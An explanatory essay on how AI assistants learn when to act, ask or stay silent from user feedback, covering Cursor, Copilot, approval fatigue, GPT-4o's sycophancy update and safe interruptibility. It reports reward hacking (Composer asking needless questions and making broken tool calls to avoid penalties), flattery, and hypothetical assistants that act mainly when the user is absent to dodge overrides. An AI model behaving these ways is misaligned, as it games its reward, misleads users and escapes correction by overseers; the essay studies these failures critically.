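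LinUCB, the method in *OLIVIA*, is a common alternative. It adds a bonus to each option's estimated reward and picks the option with the highest total. The bonus is larger when the learner has less data on that option in similar contexts. Yu and colleagues prefer LinUCB partly because the randomness in Thompson sampling can make a deployed system harder to diagnose. However, a method designed for a specific task may do better. In the simulations in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), a policy designed for requesting human help let a robot explore more ground than LinUCB or a fixed threshold did.

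Exploration has a downside for Ana too. The assistant books 3 percent of client calls without asking, even though asking looks better on the evidence so far, and she may not want it to experiment on her clients. *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models* (2026) uses hard constraints to remove some options before the learner chooses, as does the framework from Tang and colleagues.

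### Cursor Tab

Cursor has used this kind of feedback to teach a model when not to make a suggestion. The model, called Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit whenever they type or move the cursor, and can show the prediction as a suggestion, which they accept by pressing the Tab key. It handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains how the company trains the model on what users accept and reject.

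Bad suggestions distract programmers, and sometimes even a perfect model couldn't know what the user will do next. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used a separate small model to filter suggestions. The filter scored each suggestion using 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot hid those scoring below 15 percent. Cursor wanted the Tab model itself to learn when to show nothing.

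To illustrate how, Jackson and his co-authors suppose that Tab should make a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25 percent chance of accepting it. They assign a reward of 0.75 to an accepted suggestion, −0.25 to a rejected one and 0 to showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which simplifies to p − 0.25. This is positive only when p is above 25 percent, so a model that maximises its reward will show nothing below that point. (The reward that Cursor actually uses is more complicated. It also takes into account the size of a suggestion and the possibility of jumping elsewhere in the code to make more.)

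Cursor trains the model with a policy gradient method. The model's choices are partly random, and training makes high-reward choices more likely and low-reward choices less likely. The method works only with choices that the current version of the model made, so Cursor has to release each new version and collect users' reactions before the next training step. Releasing a version and collecting reactions took one and a half to two hours at the time.

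The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted its suggestions at a 28 percent higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, assuming they did the same amount of work. Almost all of the net reduction was therefore in suggestions they would have rejected.

### The designer's share of the decision

The 25 percent threshold matches Horvitz's formula, L / (L + M), where L is the loss from an unwanted action and M is the loss from missing a wanted one. When doing nothing earns zero, L is the penalty and M is the gain, so the threshold is penalty / (penalty + gain). For Tab, L is 0.25 and M is 0.75. Rewards of 3 and −1 would also give 25 percent.

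A designer can turn Ana's utilities into rewards in the same way, by measuring each option against waiting:

| | Ana wants the meeting | Ana does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | +0.7 | −0.9 |
| Ask | +0.55 | −0.2 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |

An assistant that maximises these rewards will wait, ask and act in the same ranges as before.

Tab therefore learns from users how likely they are to accept a suggestion at a given point in their code. The designer sets the 25 percent threshold by choosing the rewards, and Tab can't learn from clicks whether that threshold is right. With rewards of 0.5 and −0.5, Tab would show the same users fewer suggestions. Tab also has no basis for treating two programmers differently if they accept suggestions equally often, even if one barely notices a bad suggestion and the other loses her train of thought.

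In *Pulse* (2026), Zhuang, Liang and Ren trained a system to watch another AI agent at work and stay silent, add a reminder, or interrupt a step that conflicts with the user's preferences. The training used labelled examples, and the system earned 1 point for each correct choice. With no penalty for wrong interruptions, it interrupted 557 times in testing and was right 68 percent of the time. When they changed only the penalty, deducting 1 point for each wrong interruption, it interrupted 346 times and was right 81 percent of the time.

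In Horvitz's terms, the penalty raised L from 1 to 2 and left M at 1, which raised the threshold for interrupting rather than staying silent from a half to two-thirds. Wrong interruptions fell from about 176 to 65, but correct ones also fell, from about 381 to 281. The trade was worthwhile on both benchmarks used, where scores rose by nearly three points.

Designers can also set the wrong penalty for asking a question. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor's coding agent learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor wanted the agent to ask when a request was ambiguous, but nothing in the reward limited how often it asked. Editing fell steeply until the company noticed and changed the reward. For Ana's assistant, the equivalent mistake would be replacing the −0.2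 in the table with 0. The assistant would then ask about every vendor's webinar, since asking could only raise its score.

A learner that gets its rewards from ratings doesn't separate how likely a user is to accept an offer from how much the user minds an intrusion. *ProPerSim* (2025) trains an assistant on simulated users' satisfaction ratings of its recommendations. A low average rating could mean that users seldom want what the assistant offers, or that they usually want it but hate the occasional unwanted offer. An advantage of ratings is that they can reflect how much Ana minds an intrusion, whereas a fixed penalty can't.

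The drawback is that the threshold then depends on how Ana uses the scale. Suppose the designer counts silence as a neutral 3 out of 5 and Ana gives wanted bookings a 5. If she gives unwanted bookings a 1, the threshold is 2 / (2 + 2), or 50 percent. If she is too polite to give anything below 3, the penalty and the threshold are both zero, so the assistant will book everything.

Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) built Hedwig, a coding agent that learns when to check in from a developer's approvals and denials. It first enforces the developer's firm rules. A small statistical model then uses 13 features, such as the size of the change and the number of past denials, to score each proposed action. In the demonstration, Hedwig went ahead if the score was above 0.90, went ahead but flagged the action for later review if it was between 0.20 and 0.90, and stopped to ask if it was below 0.20.

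If that score were an exact probability of approval, a cut-off of 0.20 would mean that a needless question is four times as bad as an unwanted change. Yet Shukla and colleagues argue that missing a check-in is worse than making an extra one. The flags and firm rules partly correct for this mismatch, but a designer can easily make the same mistake by picking a threshold without working out the ratio of losses it implies. Hedwig also shifts toward fewer check-ins once a developer has approved at least 90 percent of its actions, so approvals both raise the score and relax the rules for asking.

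Hedwig's tests used only invented developers. It checked in with a cautious developer on 6 of 11 changes and with a permissive one on 4 of 11. The six included all four changes that an AI judge rated as needing the cautious developer's approval. The judge rated none of the changes as needing the permissive developer's approval.

### What waiting, asking and acting reveal

An assistant also learns different amounts from its three options. If it books a client's call, it finds out whether Ana wanted the call, provided she notices the booking. If it asks, it learns the same thing but interrupts her. If it waits, it usually learns nothing, because the log looks the same whether she was glad of the silence or would have liked help.

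Theorists call this problem apple tasting, because a person sorting apples can be sure that one is good only by biting into it. In *Apple Tasting* (2023), a learner predicts 0 or 1 for each item and gets feedback only when it predicts 1. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) describes this as one of the simplest problems in partial monitoring, the study of learners whose feedback may not reveal how well they did. Apple tasting is equivalent to a contextual bandit with two options, one of which always gives zero reward, as showing nothing does for Tab. In a newer variant, *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), the learner also chooses which item to judge next, as an assistant might with a full inbox.

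The best achievable regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so a hundred times as many messages bring only about ten times as much regret. To achieve this, the learner has to keep trying actions that have looked worse so far. Suppose the assistant can only book or wait, which puts its threshold at 0.56, and Ana cancels the first client call it books. Its counts are now 1 and 2, for an estimated acceptance rate of one in three. A greedy assistant will wait on every later client call, and since waiting never changes the counts, it will never find out that she would have welcomed nine calls in ten. Thompson sampling would book the next call with a probability of 19 percent, and if she kept that booking, the probability for the following call would rise to 41 percent.

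Too much caution can therefore go unnoticed indefinitely. Cancellations correct too much eagerness, but only if Ana notices the unwanted bookings. If she wants half of the client calls but spots only 60 percent of the unwanted bookings, she will leave 70 percent of all bookings in place. An assistant that counts these as accepted will estimate an acceptance rate of 0.70, well above its threshold of 0.56, although the share she wants is only 0.50.

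A learner may even come to prefer an option because it produces no feedback. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which its coding agent had called a tool incorrectly. Jackson and colleagues report that the agent learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

*CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on distinguishing real changes in a user's preferences from false entries planted in an agent's memory, gives asking a fixed penalty and assumes the answer is sometimes wrong. Asking is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake without asking is greater than the penalty plus the chance of a wrong answer. Suppose the assistant would misjudge 30 percent of client calls on its own, a question is a tenth as bad as a mistake, and Ana clicks the wrong button 5 percent of the time. The assistant should ask,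 because 30 is more than 10 plus 5. If the assistant is still learning, each answer also improves its estimate for the next client. It therefore makes sense for it to ask more in its first week than later.

A user may not respond to a proposal that comes too soon. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) describes simulated users who see a shortened notification of an email, ignore the assistant's proposal to schedule a meeting, and open the email to read it first. They have neither accepted nor rejected the proposal, so recording a rejection would mislead the learner. When Anthropic's Claude was the assistant, the users accepted 72 percent of its proposals directly and rejected 8 percent. They neither accepted nor rejected the remaining fifth or so straight away.

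A learner can get more from each reaction by working out what it would have done under other thresholds. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, train a language model to answer a question only if its confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise to say it doesn't know. The model learns the best threshold from users' thumbs up and down. If it answers with a confidence of 0.75 and gets a thumbs down, any threshold up to 0.75 would have led to the same answer and the same thumbs down, so it can score all of those thresholds from one reaction. With a hundred candidate thresholds, this cuts the guaranteed limit on regret to about a tenth. Ana's assistant could use the same method to learn when to book, but it still wouldn't find out whether she would have welcomed a booking it didn't make.

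### Learning from missed chances

*Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews systems that adapt to their users. In nine of the works it covers, the system learns when and how to step in, and in six it relies on rules or thresholds. Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026) report one of the best recent tests with real users in *Deep Personalization*. Their desktop assistant, Coco, watches the user's screen, keeps notes on what they are doing, and decides at each step whether to offer help. An offer scores 1 if the user engages with it and 0 if they reject it.

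Shao and colleagues recognised that a learner with only these signals might make progressively fewer offers and so receive less feedback. They therefore have Coco search its notes for times when it stayed silent and the user then got stuck, repeated the same operation or asked an AI for help. Coco treats each of these as a missed chance and revises its instructions to itself. They acknowledge that these are possible opportunities, not confirmed preferences. Someone who is stuck may want to work the problem out alone.

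Ten people used Coco in their normal work for a week. Shao and colleagues measured its performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if an assistant makes few unwanted offers and misses few chances to help. The average F1 rose from 0.199 to 0.515. On the first day, six of the ten users got no suggestions that they found helpful, but all six did later.

The rules Coco learned also became more specific. On one author's computer, it had learned by the second day to offer help when "TODO" appeared on the screen. By the fifth day, it offered help when the user was filling in a "TODO" but not when they were scrolling through the document. By the seventh, it had learned that the user welcomed help writing missing text but preferred to insert checked material without help.

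All ten people used the version that learned, so some of the improvement may have come from users getting better at working with Coco. The study also counted a missed chance only when someone asked Coco for help directly, which probably left out many times people would have liked help but didn't ask.

In tests with simulated users, learning raised the share of needs that Coco caught from 17 to 49 percent with the same underlying model, but it also raised the false-alarm rate from 5 to 25 percent. F1 rose from 0.14 to 0.81 for a simulated user described as eager and hands-on, and stayed at 0.39 for one who wanted help only when stuck. Coco improved a great deal by this measure, but F1 counts an unwanted offer and a missed chance to help as equally bad. A user who minds interruptions much more than missed help might have preferred the earlier version, which rarely offered help.

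## What acceptance, rejection and silence tell the agent

A learner that adjusts its initiative to Ana's reactions must interpret them correctly. When she clicks yes, the simplest reading is that she wanted the meeting. That is right only if she read the prompt, understood what the assistant was about to do and chose freely between yes and no. People who work with AI agents every day often click yes without doing any of this.

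### Approvals from people who have stopped reading

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97 percent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval. Part of the gap may be because most commands are safe and routine, while a plan gives people more to disagree with. But users may also be reading the plans and approving the command prompts without reading them.

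Anthropic tested how well people check permission prompts by hiring 1,053 testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. They caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

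The testers weren't risking their own work, so real users may do better. Part of the fall from 17 to 5 percent could also come from quick approvers making up more of the later results, since they get through more prompts. And Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making "auto mode" the default, which replaces most of the prompts with an automatic check that blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Still, if testers miss 19 out of 20 dangerous commands late in a session, it's hard to treat each of their approvals as a considered choice.

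Users report the same habit. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skim them, and 21 percent said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) describes a similar pattern among reviewers of AI-written code, who approved more over time and commented 28 percent less.

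Even a careful user may not know what she is approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approval prompts often show a command without its effects. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. Ana has the same problem if her assistant asks "Send the invitation?" without showing her that the subject line names a rival bidder.

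Users may click "always allow" to stop the prompts rather than to give a standing instruction. In the user study for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used the button just to dismiss prompts. Anthropic found that 62 percent of Claude Code users had either told it not to ask again about shell commands or used a mode that skips permission checks.

Approval also depends on the person giving it. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) reports that developers who accepted more suggestions in the past are more likely to accept the next one. If Ana says yes to most things because she is easygoing, her assistant could wrongly take her approvals as evidence of its own good judgment.

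### What one more yes is worth

Suppose Ana answers correctly whenever she reads a prompt and clicks yes whenever she doesn't. She then approves every call she wants, and approves an unwanted call only when she hasn't read the prompt. If she reads a share r of the prompts, a yes multiplies the odds that she wants the call by 1 / (1 − r).

The middle column below shows how a single yes changes an initial estimate of 60 percent. The last column gives 1 − 0.03 / r, the share of calls she actually wants if she approves 97 percent of them.

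| Share of prompts Ana reads | Chance she wants a call, after a yes | Share of calls she wants, if she approves 97% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 97% |
| 50% | 75% | 94% |
| 10% | 63% | 70% |
| 5% | 61% | 40% |

If she reads one prompt in twenty, another yes raises the estimate by only about a percentage point. A learner that treats the 97 percent as the share of calls she wants will be far above the action threshold of 0.82 and will book her calls without asking, even though she may want fewer than half of them.

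If frequent prompts make people stop reading, an approval carries less information the more often the assistant asks for one. A needless question takes some of Ana's attention and also makes her next answer less reliable. Horvitz's rule misses this second effect when it treats each message on its own. The effect is also a reason to ask about larger decisions, such as a plan for the week's meetings, instead of each invitation. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated clicks on "allow" should not by themselves count as evidence that a user wants the system to decide for her in future.

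### Rejections and reversals

In this simple model, a no is always meaningful, because Ana never refuses without reading. In other interfaces, rejection can be the thoughtless response. A programmer, for example, can reject a code suggestion just by continuing to type. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) found in pilot studies that rejections within 0.3 seconds were consistently blind dismissals. A learner may be able to infer from them that the moment was bad, but it can't infer anything about the code. A designer should work out which reaction gets the user back to work fastest, and give that reaction less weight.

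Some toolmakers already distinguish between kinds of rejection. In *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026) studied when JetBrains's programming tools should show suggestions. They trained their models to treat both ignored and cancelled suggestions as rejected. But when they measured users' experience, they tracked explicit cancellations, such as pressing the escape key, separately because these are more likely to indicate frustration.

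Even when a user has considered a request before saying no, it can be unclear what they are refusing. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, while debugging with it. Codex eventually stopped asking and continued with a different approach, and the user couldn't tell whether that approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues want tools to distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach. When Ana says no to "Schedule this for Thursday at 2?", she may object only to the time, so her answer is as ambiguous as her cancellation of the client's call. Separate buttons for "another time" and "no meeting" would resolve some of this ambiguity with one click.

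Undoing an action takes more effort than refusing it, so an undo is usually better evidence that something was wrong. But it only indicates a mistake if the action was wrong when the assistant took it. Ana may delete a good booking because the client has since fallen ill. The learner also has to assume that whatever she leaves in place is fine, which is a much weaker inference than treating an undo as a sign of a mistake.

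Programming is a good test of that second assumption because version histories record what people keep. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from developers who had agreed to public logging. About 59 percent of agent-written code survived into the users' saved versions. The share was 65 percent in sessions where the agent wrote virtually all the code the user kept, but those sessions introduced nearly four times as many security vulnerabilities per line as sessions where people wrote all the code themselves. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher survival rate could mean better-targeted code or less scrutiny. An agent that scored itself by survival would count both as success.

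### Complaints and silence

A complaint should count against the agent only if the agent did something wrong. Many messages that sound like complaints are ordinary steps in the work. If the assistant proposes Thursday and Ana replies, "She's in Oslo until Friday," Ana is supplying a fact the assistant may have had no way of knowing. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents, makes this distinction. Its instructions for spotting "pushback" include corrections, interruptions and changes of direction prompted by the agent's work, but exclude new information and the next step in a task. They also warn against judging by tone alone.

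Even when pushback is real, the work as a whole may be succeeding. Claude Code users in the SWE-chat data pushed back after about 46 percent of prompts. But across all the agents in the data, an AI judge scored 87.5 percent of sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success. Much of the pushback probably helped those sessions succeed. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 percent of turns, which left users to volunteer most corrections.

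A learner that records each complaint as −1 also discards the details, which are the most useful part. When Ana says "Never before ten, please", her assistant can learn exactly what to change. If it only lowers its average score for client calls, it could wait more often, even on calls at eleven that she would have welcomed.

Silence has the opposite problem, because the learner can count it as approval only by assuming that Ana would have spoken up if something had gone wrong. This assumption fails in what Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, call invisible failures, where the AI's answer is wrong or inadequate but the user doesn't notice or react, and may even thank the AI.

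How often this happens depends heavily on the user. In *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), 85.6 percent of failures were invisible among the least fluent AI users, compared with 22.1 percent among highly fluent ones. Suppose an assistant fails 30 percent of the time with both kinds of user, and nobody objects when it succeeds. Silence from a highly fluent user then lowers the chance that it failed to 9 percent, while silence from one of the least fluent lowers it only to 27 percent. An assistant that scored silence the same way for every user would therefore overestimate its success most with the people least able to catch its mistakes.

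*A paradox of AI fluency* reports that fluent users had more failures overall, because they pushed back and worked through problems with the AI, but judges their experience more positive on the whole. An assistant that counted complaints would conclude that it served these users worse than others.

### Acceptance as a reward: the Copilot study

Misreading a signal does more damage once a learner tries to increase it. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) gave an early warning of this, using data from GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. Horvitz co-wrote the study, which applied his approach with the programmer's time as the utility.

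Showing a suggestion costs the time it takes to check, and sometimes the time spent waiting for it to appear. If the programmer accepts it, she saves the difference between writing the code herself and editing the suggestion. So Copilot should show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above this threshold:

(checking time + waiting time) / (writing time after a rejection − editing time after an acceptance)

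If checking takes 5 seconds, writing takes 60, editing takes 20 and there is no wait, the threshold is 5/40, or 12.5 percent.

Mozannar and colleagues could not estimate these times well. Their best model explained only 13 percent of the variation in checking time. They therefore predicted only the chance of acceptance and hid the suggestions least likely to be accepted. Where possible, one model made this decision from the code alone, which avoided the need to generate a suggestion. A second model made the remaining decisions using the suggestion itself.

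They tested this on two weeks of records from 535 programmers at Microsoft, who had seen about 169,000 suggestions. The method could have hidden 25 percent of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected about 95 percent of those. A more aggressive version could have hidden 53 percent, of which programmers had rejected 91 percent. Because programmers accepted only 22.5 percent of all suggestions, the aggressive version would have hidden about a fifth of the ones they accepted, even though it would have raised the acceptance rate.

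Acceptance also depended on what the programmer was doing at the time, which Copilot's records didn't show. In an earlier study, 21 programmers watched their own sessions and labelled what they were doing at each point, such as thinking or checking a suggestion. Adding these labels raised the accuracy of predictions from 62 to 84 percent. Ana's answers to the same prompt might vary just as much depending on whether she is reading her mail or trying to finish a report.

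The warning came from a second experiment, on which suggestion to show. Mozannar and colleagues suspected that a system rewarded for acceptances would select short fragments, because the first line of a suggestion is more likely to be right than all of it. If each of five lines has an independent 90 percent chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only 59 percent. They used a model that predicts acceptance to score every opening fragment of the known solutions to 164 programming problems, from the first token (a word or part of one) to the complete code. When the model was given at least one line of the solution, the highest-scoring fragment fell within the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 problems, and was a single token for at least 40.

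The model had learned only from suggestions that Copilot had shown, which may have been mostly short, so the experiment doesn't prove that rewarding acceptance alone causes the bias. But such a reward does give an assistant an incentive to split up its suggestions. In Ana's case, an assistant that earns a point for every yes can get three points for one meeting by asking "Reply to the client?", then "Thursday?", then "At 2?"

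GitHub adopted a minimal version of the filter and later realised that its original goal for Copilot, the highest possible acceptance rate, could favour a high volume of short, simple suggestions. GitHub's *The road to better completions* (October 2025) explains that the company added other measures, including how many accepted characters stay in the code. An early version of the newly trained model then produced long completions padded with comments, so GitHub began penalising needless commentary.

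When JetBrains later tested filters on live users, de Moor and colleagues found that the filters raised acceptance rates by 33 to 48 percent, depending on the programming language. The share of code that came from suggestions, however, fell by 10 to 14 percent. The fall was not statistically significant, with only about 60 to 150 users in each group, but it's what we would expect if the filters also hid some useful suggestions. A company that measured only acceptance would have seen the improvement and missed this possible loss.

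### Ratings and the GPT-4o update

Users give ratings deliberately, which seems to avoid some of these problems. But the learner can be wrong to assume that a thumbs up means the answer served the user well, because people also reward answers that please them.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, among other changes. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift towards flattery because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

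The ratings therefore weren't the sole cause. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each beneficial when looked at separately, may have combined to produce the result. OpenAI still considers ratings useful, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong.

The problem also got through testing. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small group of users, but none of the checks before release specifically measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI chose to rely on the positive numbers and released the update. The trial's measures included thumbs up and down, the same kind of feedback that had helped train the model. If users reward flattery, a model that flatters them will do well in both training and the trial.

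OpenAI spent the next two days monitoring use and feedback, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It has since committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials look good. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

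The gap between immediate and later judgments also appears in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which examined conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. In data from users who had given feedback, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this got a thumbs up more often than the baseline. Some users sent personal messages that the AI had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the risk of harm, since they couldn't follow people's lives, and they allow that some users may really want to defer to an AI. But if Ana rates a warm email to a client as soon as she reads it, she doesn't yet know how the client will take it.

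### How Composer learned to ask instead of edit

An agent can also raise its score by avoiding the actions that people judge. Cursor's coding agent, Composer, did this by asking questions to put off risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made. Suppose, for illustration, that a good edit earned 1 point, a bad one lost 1, and a question scored 0. An edit with a 30 percent chance of being good would lose 0.4 points on average, so the agent would score higher by asking a question, even if the request was clear and the answer couldn't help.

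A better reward would reverse the incentive after a few questions, when further delay would be worse than risking a bad edit, and the agent would start the work. Jackson and colleagues say the incentive failed to reverse because of a quirk in their reward function. In the invented example, the tenth question scores 0 just like the first, so the agent never has a reason to stop. The user's reactions might not give it one either, because people tend to answer a reasonable question without complaining.

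Cursor noticed the fall in edits through monitoring and modified the reward until the behaviour stabilised. In the example, one remedy would be to subtract 0.5 points for each question. The agent would then edit whenever its chance of success was above 25 percent. The penalty would also discourage some useful questions.

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live users gives a model more ways to cheat, but argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users have work to finish and are less forgiving, so each attempt to cheat becomes in effect a "bug report". Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model.

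That last claim is true, but Composer's reward didn't meet its condition. Rewards drawn from live use had encouraged the needless questions, and the company noticed the problem by watching a separate measure, the rate of edits. The GPT-4o episode supports the argument better, since two days of general use revealed what the trial had missed. In both cases, though, each company had many users, and staff who were looking for problems.

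An assistant that learns from Ana alone has neither. If it starts asking about every client's call, she may assume such assistants work this way and keep answering. Its maker could at least track how often it waits, asks and acts, keep those figures out of the reward, and tell her when they change.

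## How a learning agent treats an override

When Ana cancels a client call that her assistant has booked, the cancellation can serve as a command, as evidence about what she wants, or as a penalty. As a command, it stops the assistant from sending the invitation. As evidence, it changes the assistant's estimate of what she will want with the next client. As a penalty, it is a negative number in the reward that the assistant learns to maximise. A designer can build in any of these without the others. For example, a plain cancel button is only a command, while an assistant that deducted a point from its score but still sent the invitation would treat her cancellation only as a penalty.

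Robotics researchers have studied overrides in detail, because people often take over from a robot in the middle of a task. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) use the override as a penalty. The step just before a person intervenes gets a reward of −1, every other step gets 0, and the robot learns to minimise interventions. The person needs to recognise that something is going wrong, but doesn't need to know the right action. For example, when a safety driver rightly slams on the brakes before a collision, the car should learn to avoid getting into that position rather than learn to slam on the brakes. In simulations, this method did two to three times as well on average as the best methods that imitate people's corrections. It assumes that people are more likely to step in after a worse action.

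*OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the override mainly as evidence. When a person takes over, the system stores the person's action as preferred and the robot's proposal as rejected. It uses the person's action, which the robot carried out, to estimate how well actions work, and uses the rejected proposal only for comparison. It also gives the preference less weight as the robot's own estimates come to favour its current action over the person's. This makes sense if the estimates are good, but a robot with bad estimates could discount the corrections it most needs. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) extends each correction to the next several situations that the software predicts.

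It is unclear how much an override reveals. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to step in when progress had stalled, often with corrections worse than what a well-trained robot would have done. The robot's action when they stepped in was about as good as the actions they let pass, so a learner that penalizes the last step may be penalizing the wrong one. Full reinforcement learning can assign part of the penalty to earlier steps, but a bandit can't. If Ana cancels the third booking of the morning because the first two annoyed her, a bandit penalizes only the third.

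In all of these systems, an override takes effect at once, as a command. The agent may also learn to make overrides rarer without doing what the user wants, depending on what it infers from them and how they affect its reward. The two hypothetical assistants below obey every override but learn the wrong thing from them.

### An assistant that relies on repairs

Suppose 60 percent of the bookings the assistant makes when clients propose calls are right, and each of those earns a reward of 1. Ana repairs the other 40 percent by changing the time or rewriting the invitation. A repaired booking earns 0.6, because the meeting goes ahead but she had to fix it. Booking without asking then earns 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84 on average. If asking earns 0.8, the assistant will learn to book without asking.

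Suppose Ana goes on holiday and nobody repairs the assistant's errors, so each one scores −2. Acting then scores 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2. The assistant's earlier score for acting included the benefit of her repairs. If she catches only a share c of the errors, acting scores −0.2 + 1.04c, which beats asking only if she catches more than 96 percent of them.

This assistant depends on overrides rather than avoiding them. That may even be the best arrangement while Ana is there, if 0.6 fairly reflects the trouble she goes to. But someone might see the score of 0.84 and wrongly conclude that the assistant can work without her.

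A designer could make the dependence worse by rewarding overrides. Teegavarapu and colleagues give their robot a bonus for the corrections people make, to encourage it to explore similar actions. With a single set of value estimates, the bonus would also raise the value of the actions that made people step in, and the robot would learn to repeat them. The researchers prevent this by keeping a second set of estimates without the bonus and using it to value what happens after each action.

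### An assistant that acts when nobody is watching

Suppose the assistant scores −1 when Ana overrides a booking and +1 when she says nothing, and 40 percent of its bookings are unwanted. When she is at her desk, she overrides every unwanted booking, so booking scores an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. When she is away, she overrides only one in eight of the unwanted bookings, or 5 in every 100 bookings overall, so booking scores an average of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. If asking scores 0.5 in both cases, the assistant will learn to ask when she is at her desk and to book when she is away.

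A contextual bandit will learn this from any feature that correlates with her absence, such as the time of day or a long meeting in her calendar.

The assistant still obeys every cancellation immediately. But by booking only when the user is out and can't object at the time, it cuts the share of its bookings that she cancels from 40 to 5 percent, while the share she doesn't want stays at 40 percent. Of every 100 bookings, 35 are unwanted and stay in her calendar.

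A heavier penalty for overrides doesn't solve the problem, because it makes the assistant more cautious everywhere but still leaves it much bolder when she is out. The penalty would have to exceed 9 points for asking to score higher than booking in her absence. At 9 points, the assistant would book in her presence only if it was more than 95 percent sure that she wanted the call, but in her absence it would need to be only 60 percent sure.

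### Safe interruptibility

In both examples, the assistant learns from the pattern of Ana's overrides as it would from any other fact about its surroundings. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) looked for learners that don't do this. They illustrate the problem with a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying them in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners would rather it fetched boxes.

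"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour instead of an event in its environment. During the interruption, the robot follows a substitute policy, such as standing still. The paper calls a learner safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it still learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Such a learner has no reason to prevent or seek interruptions.

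Whether a learner is safely interruptible can depend on one term in its calculations. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both estimate an action's value as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. Q-learning calculates that future value from the best action available in the next situation, while Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes. If a person shuts the robot down outside, Sarsa lowers its estimate for going out, but Q-learning still values going out as if the robot will carry on and fetch the box. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa isn't. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it instead uses the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption.

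The proof has a condition that conflicts with the requirement that every override take effect at once. If people always interrupt a learner in the same situation, it may never find out what its other actions would do there. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the interruption fail some of the time after someone presses the button, with a probability that shrinks towards zero as learning goes on. That may be tolerable in a simulation, but in Ana's mailbox some of her early cancellations wouldn't work.

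They also assume that the designers have already given the robot the correct reward. The shutdowns in the rain contain no information about whether fetching boxes is worthwhile, so the robot loses nothing by ignoring them. Ana's cancellations, however, are often the only information the assistant has about which calls she wants.

### Chosen and executed actions

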